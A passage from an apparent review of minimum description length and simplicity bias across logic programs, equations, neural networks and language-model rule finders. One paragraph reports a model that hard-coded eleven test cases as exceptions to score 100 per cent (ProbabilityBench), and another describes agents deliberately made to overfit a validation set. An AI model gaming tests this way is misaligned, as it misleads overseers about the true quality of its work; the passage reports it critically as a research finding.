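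### Code, sample size, noise and the origin of the data

MDL did worst with few examples in Hocquette and Cropper's logic programs, but its advantage with equations was greatest when data were scarce. On one of Kronberger and colleagues' benchmarks with 50 observations, the equations selected using MDL accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the test data, while those selected using BIC predicted less accurately than a constant. With 1,000 observations, the two methods did almost equally well.

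Part of the explanation is that a rule can save more bits on a measurement than on a yes-or-no label. A label needs at most one bit, so predicting five labels saves at most five bits, which can justify only a very short rule. An equation that reduces the typical error to a tenth saves about 3.3 bits per measurement, or 166 bits on 50 measurements. Another part of the explanation is that AIC and BIC were used to choose among equations, some with 100 symbols or more, many of which fitted the noise. Popper's tasks limited the form of the programs, which probably left less room for overfitting.

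Counting in units instead of bits can also change which rule the learner chooses. One of Hocquette and Cropper's tasks concerns relations between people in a university department, with 64 positive and 24,585 negative examples. The tie-break learner found a rule with five literals that covers five positive examples and two negative ones. In units, the rule removes five mistakes but adds two mistakes and five literals, so the MDL learner rejected it. In bits, giving the labels separately for the seven examples the rule covers and for all the others saves about 39 bits, because positive examples are so rare that picking out the 64 takes many bits. Naming five relations from the 12 available takes about 18 bits, which leaves about 21 to specify the variables and the number of mistakes. An MDL learner that counted in bits might therefore have accepted the rule.

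Using size only as a tie-break has limited effect on noisy data, because a learner that minimises mistakes first will keep any addition to its program that fits even one mislabelled example, however long the addition is. MDL can leave such additions out. On five of the noisy domains, all with a moderately large and balanced set of examples, it was more accurate than both the learner that only counted mistakes and the one with the tie-break. On four others, including the university task, it was less accurate than both.

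The contrast between synthetic and real data is hard to interpret because 11 of the 13 real domains in Hocquette and Cropper's study are noisy, compared with one of the 12 synthetic ones. The tie-break may have failed on real data because the underlying rules are complex, as they suggest, or because the labels contain mistakes.

The string-editing tasks help to separate the two explanations. The examples are real data from users of online forums, but they have no noise, and minimising size improved accuracy on them. Each user also had an edit in mind and gave examples of it, so there was an intended concept, probably one that a person could state briefly. In the other real domains, such as predicting which molecules cause cancer in rodents, nobody started with a rule in mind. The benefit of small programs may therefore depend less on whether the data are real than on whether the labels came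 from a rule that somebody was trying to convey.

The way researchers draw the test cases can also hide a long rule's overfitting. One of Kronberger and colleagues' data sets was a series of measurements from a distillation tower. On this data set, the equations selected using AIC had the best test results, and even very long equations showed no sign of overfitting. This is probably because someone had shuffled the series before dividing it, so many test measurements were taken close in time to training measurements. An equation that had fitted temporary conditions in the tower would still do well on such a test, but might fail on measurements from a later month.

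## Description length in neural networks

The length of a logic program or an equation can be measured by counting its symbols. A trained neural network has no such formula to measure, because it is mostly a list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its units affect one another.

The number of weights is a poor guide to the complexity of the learned rule, because the designer usually fixes it before training and it stays the same whatever the network learns. A network with 10 million weights stored at 32 bits each takes 320 million bits, even if every weight is zero and the network always gives the same answer. At that length, the Occam bound would need more than 220 million examples to put any limit on the error. Yet networks with far more weights than examples often predict new cases well. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep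 Learning* that researchers can often compress trained networks heavily, so the networks' true complexity may be much lower than the number of weights suggests.

### Encoding the weights, the training or the answers

Instead of counting symbols, one can encode the weights more compactly. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, encode each weight as a fraction. A whole number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits, because d + 1 bits before the digits mark how many digits there are. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5.

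A code like this also counts digits that hardly affect the network's answers. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with a network that solves a counting task, with weights that took about 274 bits to encode. They then trained it further by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This raised the total to about 5,500 bits but barely changed the test score. A code can also miss patterns among the weights. If it encodes each weight separately, a thousand copies of the same number take a thousand times as many bits as one.

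The prequential code avoids storing the weights. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of the stored weights can greatly overstate the information in a large network trained on little data. The drawback of the prequential code is that its length depends on the learner as well as the rule.

Another way to measure a network's complexity is to compress its answers instead of its weights. If a task has seven yes-or-no attributes, there are 128 possible cases, and the answers form a string of 128 bits. Two networks that give the same answers then have the same complexity, however different their weights are. This works only for small tasks, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. Ordinary compression programs also miss many regularities. For example, they cannot compress the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them.

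### A network that loses count

Many designers add a penalty for large weights to the training error to discourage overfitting. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Neither measures how much information the weights contain. Abudy and colleagues point out that 0.1 is 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 is 1117/50,000. The fraction code needs 13 bits for the first and 57 for the second, but L1 and L2 penalise the first more.

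The MDL alternative is to minimise |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to encode the network and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. This is the two-part code again, and its second part is the error that designers already minimise when training a network to predict symbols.

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a grammar, are a convenient test of this objective because the intended concept is known exactly. For example, the language aⁿbⁿ contains strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, like the 0ⁿ1ⁿ of the shortcut example. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. To predict where the string ends, it has to count the a's.

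Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one symbol to the next, on strings with n up to 21. They tried 3,360 combinations of settings, including L1 and L2 penalties, and picked the network that did best on strings with n from 22 to 71. They then tested it on every n up to 1,500, scoring only the symbols that the earlier part of the string determines.

| Network | Accuracy for n from 1 to 1,500 | First failure |
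|---|---|---|
| Best trained LSTM | 77.3% | n = 73 |
| LSTM of the same size, built by hand | 100% | none |

The trained network began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73, just beyond the longest strings used to select it. Its count was slightly off, and by that length the error was large enough to change which strings it accepted. The hand-built network is correct for any n.

Both networks fit the training strings almost equally well, so the penalty determines which one scores better. The hand-built network needs weights as large as 127 to make its internal switches open and close completely. A weight of 127 takes only 19 bits in the fraction code, but L2 penalizes its square, which is 16,129. With the weakest L2 penalty, the best score (lower is better) in the region around the hand-built network was about 37,200, against 42 around the trained one. Under MDL the order was reversed,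 with 3,920 around the hand-built network and 5,880 around the trained one.

This is good evidence that L2 can make an exact solution score worse than an inexact one. It is weaker evidence for MDL, because the comparison covers only two networks and some of their neighbours. A third network could have a shorter description than both and still be wrong, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do exact networks stay exact?

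Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages. For each language, they started a search from a network that solves the task exactly and checked whether the search moved away from it. They used a genetic algorithm, which alters a population of networks much as genetic programming alters equations. It could add or remove units and connections as well as change weights.

The table shows how far the final network's code length on the test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum. In the runs without a penalty, the researchers capped the network at about three times the size of the exact network.

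| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simple English sentences | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The result for aⁿbⁿ shows how MDL prevents overfitting. Without a penalty, the search found a network that encoded the training strings in 44 fewer bits than the exact network did. But that network took 430 bits to describe, compared with 139 for the exact one. MDL favors the exact network because the 291 extra bits needed to describe the other outweigh the 44 it saves on the data. For the same reason, MDL rules out a patch that is longer than the exceptions it removes.

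When the search could change only weights, MDL also had the smallest gap or tied for it, although all the methods were within 0.2 per cent of the minimum on the two counting tasks. In a third experiment, gradient descent moved away from the exact solution on all three tasks tried, by at most about 5 per cent, whether it used L1, L2 or no penalty. Gradient descent cannot minimise |H| because the length of a fraction changes in jumps, so it has no slope to follow.

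Abudy and colleagues conclude that only MDL consistently preserves exact solutions or compresses them, but their figures contain two exceptions. On strings with two kinds of brackets, MDL replaced the exact 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed 9 more bits to encode the training strings. This reduced the total length, but the new network was only approximately correct. On the English sentences, MDL cut the network from 870 bits to 414 without losing any accuracy on the training data. The shorter network was a shortcut, however, because it gave zero probability to a correct next word in the test.

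The percentages also hide errors on long strings, because each test string is weighted by its probability and long strings are rare. Under the grammar in the 2024 experiment, only about one string in 2,600 has an n above 21. The L1 network for aⁿbⁿ in the table is within 0.2 per cent of the minimum, but it too gave a correct symbol a probability of zero. A small gap therefore does not show that a network has learned to count.

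### Training from scratch, and its cost

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), which introduced these networks, provides better evidence about long strings. Its MDL search started from random networks instead of exact ones. The resulting networks were small enough for the researchers to understand completely, and for six of eight tasks they proved that a network found this way is correct on inputs of any length.

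With 500 training strings, the MDL networks scored 100 per cent on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and two related counting tasks, where the best ordinary networks scored between 98.9 and 99.9 per cent. On matched brackets of one kind, the MDL network scored 100 per cent and the best ordinary network 10.8 per cent. MDL was less reliable with only 100 strings, scoring 68.6 per cent on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, while the best ordinary network scored 99.8 per cent.

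The search takes a lot of computation. Lan and colleagues ran each task three times, and each run kept 250 populations of 500 networks for 25,000 generations, or about three billion candidate networks. A search like this is feasible for networks with a handful of units, but not for language models with billions of weights. These experiments are therefore more informative about which networks the objective favours than about how to train useful ones.

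### The bias of untrained networks

Ordinary training objectives have no term for description length, but networks still tend to learn simple rules. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trace this tendency to the functions that networks compute before training.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis took a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, set its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded its answers to all 128 possible inputs each time. They measured the complexity K of each string of answers with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated pieces, as common compression programs do. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. The probability of a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, the same weighting Solomonoff gave to programs.

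The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, but the probability that a random network computes any particular one falls at about the same rate. A random network was therefore about equally likely to compute a function of low, medium or high complexity.

A slightly weaker bias does not give this balance. If the probability of each function of complexity K fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of 100 bits would together be about a trillion times as likely as functions of 20 bits. Mingard and colleagues observed this effect when they drew the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network nearly always computed a complex one, and training did not overcome this tendency.

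This explains why the bias helps only when the intended concept is simple. After training on 64 of the 128 cases, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit the examples. If one of them is simple, it has a large share of the probability and the network is likely to find it. If the labels have no structure, the examples rule out nearly all the simple functions, leaving a huge number of complex ones that have similar probabilities and disagree about the other 64 cases.

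In another experiment, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. The error was lowest when this limit equalled the complexity of the intended concept. As they raised the limit, the error grew in proportion for a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data, as the Occam bound suggests. The error hardly changed for the strongly biased network, because its bias had the same effect as a limit without anyone having to know the concept's complexity.

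The bias can also be too strong. Across 1,000 training runs for each concept, the function the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the intended one, while the weakly biased network tended to learn more complex functions. Murphy and Pazzani's smallest decision trees were also too simple.

Experiments on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), gave similar results. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution made untrained networks more complex and trained ones less accurate. All these tests were in-distribution, using either the rest of the same table or more images from the same collection, so they give no reason to expect the simpler rule to be right on cases from another source.

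### Tasks that need a different bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for real tasks on which the simplicity bias does harm. Earlier work had linked this bias to the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. The most common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Teney and colleagues let the function's shape vary freely and searched for the one that gave the most accurate networks on each data set. To measure a network's complexity, they added up how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

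On image classification, the search gained almost nothing over ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it found a smooth version that designers already use. The bias of standard networks therefore suits this task, probably because researchers developed them largely on images.

The results were different when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Networks with the new activation functions were more accurate and computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change in an input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a network biased towards smooth functions has difficulty learning this. But the best level of complexity varied between tables, and for some it was low.

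Modular arithmetic gave the clearest improvement. On addition modulo 27, the new networks learned about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. For this kind of task, the search found a wave-like activation function, which repeats at regular intervals as remainders do. The resulting networks are complex by Teney and colleagues' measure because their output rises and falls many times. Yet the rule is short in any language that has a symbol for "mod", and the new activation function in effect adds that symbol to the network's vocabulary. For these tasks, the problem may be a poorly chosen description language more than a preference for simplicity.

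One experiment tested shortcuts out of distribution. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and in training either part alone predicted the label. In the test, only one part matched the label and the other was random. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function chosen to favour the photograph shifted the networks towards it, though with enough training they returned mainly to the digit. To correct the bias this way, the researchers had to know in advance which cue they wanted and have images in which only that cue predicted the label.

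### Measuring what a network has absorbed

Other recent work tries to improve the measure of length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know how much a model learns from fine-tuning, meaning further training on a particular task. Little absorbed information could mean that the model already had the ability and needed only a prompt to use it. Their measure is

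excess description length = prequential code length − n × test loss,

where n is the number of training labels and the test loss is the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new label.

The subtraction removes the bits used for memorised labels. For the learner that only lists the multiples of 7 it has seen, regret included all 590 bits of the prequential message. But the finished list would need about as many bits to encode the labels of 1,000 new numbers, so the excess is close to zero. The learner that found one divisor among eight makes no errors on new numbers, so nothing is subtracted and its excess is the full 3 bits.

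Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make predictions worse. They support the definition with small worked models and leave experiments on real networks to a companion paper. They define the test data as coming from the same distribution as the training data, so the excess does not measure out-of-distribution generalization. By this measure, a network that learned to use the red pixel in the cat and dog photographs would have absorbed information, just as one that learned to recognize the animals would. Rare cases also hardly affect the measure, even when they distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

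Finzi and colleagues include computing time in the definition of description length. Among all programs that can run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with it. They call this program's length the epiplexity of the data. The rest of the total measures what looks random to an observer with that much computing time. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity.

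The time limit can also lengthen the description of a simple concept. The rules of chess are short, and so is the instruction to play a move that wins against any reply, but nobody can carry out that instruction by checking every possible game. A program that has to choose quickly needs much more structure. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules alone and ended up with a large network. The shortest statement of an intended concept may therefore be much shorter than any rule a network could use.

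They estimate epiplexity with either the prequential code or a more rigorous "requential" code. In the requential code, a teacher network trained on the real data generates artificial examples for a student network, and the message has to encode only the difference between their predictions. The prequential estimate is usually larger, but the two often rank data sets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) credits Zhang and Levin with a later approximation that gradient methods can use, and finds that this approximation favours a more even spread of variation when the total is fixed.

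Finzi and colleagues compared their measure, epiplexity, with out-of-distribution results. Models trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to do better on other tasks. In one experiment, presenting the same data in a different order made it harder to predict but increased both epiplexity and out-of-distribution performance. More bits in the learned program went with better results. This need not contradict Occam's razor, because the comparison is between data sets, not between rival rules for one data set. A network can learn more that is useful elsewhere from a richer data set, even if the shortest rule that fits the data is still the best one to choose. The researchers add that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task, because the measure does not account for whether the learned structure is relevant to that task.

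Shaw and colleagues return to the two-part code and prove that some versions can capture any regularity in a transformer's weights. Their construction uses some of the weights as an interpreter and stores a program in the part of the input that the interpreter reads. The network's description is then roughly as long as the program. As the transformer's size and running time increase, the shortest description approaches the shortest that any two-part code could give, to within a constant. This is the invariance theorem applied to networks, and it has the same weakness when the rules are short.

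They also designed a version that gradient descent can minimise, whereas Lan and Abudy had to use genetic search. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a hand-built network that was highly compressible and generalised well, but standard training methods never found such a network from random starting weights. The result therefore leaves open whether training on this objective would produce rules that hold out of distribution.

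## Language models as rule finders

A language model can write its rule as a sentence, a formula or a program, so the rule's length is easy to count. On Batzoglou's INDUCTION and ABD benchmarks, the long formulas that models wrote often failed on new worlds. Two further questions are whether models choose a short explanation when several fit, and whether limiting length keeps them from overfitting.

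### Explanations in invented worlds

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested the first question with small worlds of categories with invented names, so that a model could not rely on facts from its training. In one world, rompuses and sarpers are kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. The model reads that all three are rainy and has to explain why. The intended answer is "dalpists are rainy", a statement that the researchers removed from the description of the world. In other problems, they removed a person's category or a link between two categories.

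"Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" also explains the observations, but it splits them into cases. Sun and Saparov call such an answer weakly correct, and call an answer strongly correct only if it matches the hidden statements exactly. They also calculate a quality score by averaging how many times the explanations use each statement in the answer, then dividing by the same average for the intended answer. The intended answer, "Dalpists are rainy", explains three observations and each of the narrower statements explains one, so the split answer scores a third. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

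In their example, the intended answer has three statements, each used three times: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A rival answer keeps the first two, replaces the third with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. The explanations use its five statements ten times, an average of two uses per statement compared with three for the intended answer, so it scores 0.67.

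This quality score measures how much each statement contributes, rather than how long the text is. Three annotators picked the best and most concise of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions. The score agreed with the majority's choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule of thumb based on length and 33 per cent expected from guessing. The length rule may have done poorly because a short answer can leave something unexplained.

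With one hidden statement and one level of categories, models were generally right more than 80 per cent of the time. With several hidden statements, adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 for every model compared except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. In worlds with four levels, which had about 47 stated facts and 6.6 hidden statements, models still explained all the observations in at least 20 per cent of problems but rarely found the intended statements. The strongest models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, gave weakly correct answers to nearly all the problems with few levels, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the worlds grew.

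Sun and Saparov describe four common errors. Some answers reverse a relation, such as "rompuses are dalpists" for "dalpists are rompuses", and some mention categories or people that are not in the problem. Others add a statement that follows from one already given, or repeat an observation as its own explanation. Only the last two are failures of simplicity, since reversed or invented statements usually explain nothing.

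Sun and Saparov's printed prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but don't ask for as few as possible. Models may therefore have produced some of the extra statements because the prompts didn't say that these counted against the answer. Eight worked examples with the same number of levels as the test problems improved strong accuracy in the larger worlds, while simpler examples made little difference. Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human-level parsimony, but the people in their study chose between answers instead of writing their own.

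The benchmark also makes the simplest explanation correct by definition and does not test answers on new individuals. It therefore measures whether models tend to give simple explanations and gives no evidence that such explanations are more often true.

### What next-token training rewards

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect some preference for simple rules in in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. When a network is trained to predict each label in a series of labelled cases from the cases before it, training minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the true labels using its predictions. This total is the length of the prequential code.

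Alice and Bob used a fixed learner to send their labels. Here, training adjusts the learner so that its messages are short on average over many tasks. A learner can send a short message only if it finds the rule from few examples, and simple rules generally need fewer. Training therefore favours simple rules that fit the examples, even though it never measures a rule's length.

The message is enough to recover the labels only if the receiver already has the learner, so the learner's length has to count too. A learner that had memorised one data set could encode it in almost no bits, but the learner's description would be long. Elmoznino and colleagues discourage such memorisation by training on many data sets at once.

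A rule can then be simple for the learner just because it was common in training. The learner that considered eight equally likely divisors needed 3 bits to identify 7. If half its training tasks had used 7, it would start with a probability of one half for 7 and need only 1 bit, although the rule would have as many symbols as before.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the theory by training two transformers of the same design. One was trained to predict the label of a new case. The other was trained to predict the label of a case already in its prompt, an objective that rewards only fit to the cases given. Both first compressed the prompt into a short summary, so that the second could not look up the answer. The tasks were fitting straight-line relations and sums of waves, and playing the code-breaking game Mastermind.

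With few examples, the first network made smaller errors on new cases than the second in all three tasks, and its advantage was larger on the harder ones. With many examples the difference disappeared, as one would expect if fit then dominates the total description. In a separate test on 15 noisy points, the second network fitted curves with high-power terms that the true curve lacked. The two networks differed only in what they had to predict, so these results are good evidence that the training objective produces the preference.

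The objective does not guarantee that a network will reach the shortest message. The in-context learner did better than ordinary networks trained afresh on each Mastermind data set when examples were few, but worse when they were plentiful, because it underfitted. GPT-4 did worse at predicting Mastermind answers than a baseline that used only how often each answer had appeared. The test used GPT-4's immediate predictions, so it provides little evidence about current models that reason before answering, but it does show that training on a wide range of text need not produce short messages on an unfamiliar task.

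Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found that their transformers had a similar preference, consistently choosing the simplest sufficient type of process when a more complex type could imitate it perfectly. They explain this preference with Bayes' rule and also report it in GPT-4 on Boolean function tasks.

### Programs and hidden cases

When a model writes its rule as a program, anyone can run it on cases the model did not see. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) had nine models write hypotheses for 1,500 problems from four sets of puzzles, including list functions, where a rule turns one list of numbers into another, and the coloured grids of ARC. Each problem showed one to four examples. Of 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 fitted the examples, and the share that also passed hidden tests fell as the number of hidden cases rose from one to four.

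He and colleagues argue that many of the failures are reasonable hypotheses, because so few examples cannot determine the rule. Suppose the examples turn 1, 10 and 100 into 1. "Always answer 1" and "reverse the digits" both fit, but for 20 the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. The first is shorter in most programming languages, yet the teacher could easily have meant the second. The study did not measure program length, so it does not show whether the shorter of two programs that fit the examples was more likely to pass.

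*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a method that chooses among programs proposed by a language model by their errors on held-out examples, not by their length. From 200 labelled examples, it often recovered rules such as "the string is a palindrome" or "the number is prime". Many of the programs were short, and they worked on inputs far longer than those in training, where transformers trained by gradient descent often failed. This is encouraging evidence for expressing rules as programs, but the model already knew what palindromes and primes are, and the comparison does not separate the effect of brevity from that of prior knowledge.

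*ProbabilityBench* (2026) describes a program with patches that inflated its test score. The task was to detect hidden transfers from a tag in the data. Some innocent cases matched the tag by accident, so even the best possible rule would make mistakes. A model with access to the test labels wrote a program that applied the right rule but listed eleven of these accidental matches as exceptions. The program scored 100 per cent on the test, but its expected accuracy, calculated from the true probability of each label, was 96.2 per cent, below the best possible rule's 98.2 per cent. Deleting the file of test labels changed none of its answers, because the eleven cases were now part of the program. Reading the program would reveal the patches, which the test score does not show.

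### Other agents as programs

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predicted behaviour using programs written by a language model. Their method, ROTE, shows the model about 20 steps taken by a character in a grid and asks for Python programs that would produce them. It weights each program by how well it predicts the observed steps, then runs the programs to predict the next ones. Scripted characters followed rules such as "move left until you hit a wall, then right". There were six possible actions, and with its best settings ROTE correctly predicted 52 per cent of the next ten actions for scripted characters and 33 per cent for people. The programs also predicted a scripted character's moves in a new grid better than rival methods did, though less accurately than in the original grid.

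Across runs with different numbers of candidate programs, accuracy was higher when the programs were shorter on average. The same was true in a household simulator whose characters were language models. Jha and colleagues stress that the likelihood, which measures how well a program fits the observed steps, did not take length into account, and they conclude that the method naturally favours simple programs.

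But the method also favoured short programs in two other ways. The prompt asked for concise code, and each program's prior weight was the product of the probabilities the language model gave its tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 0.9, a program with 100 extra tokens starts with about 1/38,000 of the shorter program's weight. The number of candidates may also have affected both length and accuracy. The result is consistent with Occam's razor, but it is weak evidence that short programs do better without any pressure towards brevity.

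### Research strategies in 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested more directly whether a limit on length prevents overfitting. Researchers often compare many models on one validation set, a collection of labelled cases kept for that purpose. After enough attempts, the best score may be partly luck. They gave this task of trying many models to agents based on Claude Opus, on eight data sets that ranged from census records to language modelling.

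An "explorer" agent tried out models and saw their validation scores. A "compressor" then summarised the successful strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" received only this summary and the training data, and built a model. The summary was therefore meant to be the only way information about the validation set could reach the reproducer's model.

This makes a form of the Occam bound apply. If a message has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and the validation set has n cases, then with probability 1 − δ the reproducer's validation error differs from its true error by at most

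√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6 percentage points for 50,000 validation cases and 20 points for 5,000. Bertran and colleagues accept that this is loose, since it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also counts only information from the validation set, so it leaves out the length of the finished model's weights, which may include millions fitted to the training data.

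The explorers produced 41 successive best models. With 32-token messages, the reproducers came within 5 per cent of the explorer's validation result for 38 of them. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

The 5 per cent tolerance is generous enough that reproducers given a blank message would pass on two of the datasets. On fresh data, they were right on 91.1 per cent of sentences from film reviews and 79.2 per cent of census records, while the final models in a parallel set of runs reached 94.3 and 81.9 per cent. The message clearly mattered on the gene-expression data, where reproducers with a blank message reached 61.8 per cent and the final model in the parallel runs reached 74.9.

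Those parallel runs tested a different limit by telling the explorer only whether each model it submitted beat the previous best. Each run had 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, and the first submission always counted as one. Seven improvements can therefore occur in about 14 million ways, so the validation set contributes at most 24 bits of information to the model that makes the seventh improvement. These explorers did as well as those that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the bound limited the difference between validation and true accuracy to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the search. The measured gap between accuracy on the validation set and on fresh data was between 0.0 and 1.9 points. This part of the study is stronger because the bound covers the explorer's own model and does not depend on a tolerance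 for reproduction.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They let explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. Of 102 best models, 38 did more than 10 per cent better on validation than on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match any of these 38 or six of the other 64.

Failure to reproduce was a good indicator of overfitting, but it does not show that the overfitted strategies were long. "Train on the validation examples too" takes only a few tokens. The reproducers could not follow it because they did not have those examples and were instructed to ignore any such advice. The strategy is short only for a reader who already has the validation set. Otherwise, the message would have to include the examples and would be very long.

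### What the reader already knows

The successful messages also relied on their reader's existing knowledge. One told the reproducer to fine-tune DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with tens of millions of weights. The name takes only a few tokens, but a reader unfamiliar with DistilBERT would need the weights or instructions for training them.

The bound permits this as long as the reader's knowledge does not depend on the validation set. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang illustrated this condition with an imaginary referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from reuse of the test data. A language model may not meet the condition, because its training text could include the validation examples or reports of which methods work on them. Bertran and colleagues reply that the explorers had to search for good strategies and that the reproducers did worse when messages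 became very short. Both facts suggest that the models had not simply memorised the answers, but they accept that only data collected after a model's training would test this properly.

Background knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether a written rule captures a concept. A rule that uses the word "cat" does not show how its reader recognises cats. A program is easier to check, because everyone who runs it with the same software gets the same answers. But a program can be short because it calls a large library or another trained network, and then its length leaves out most of the rule.
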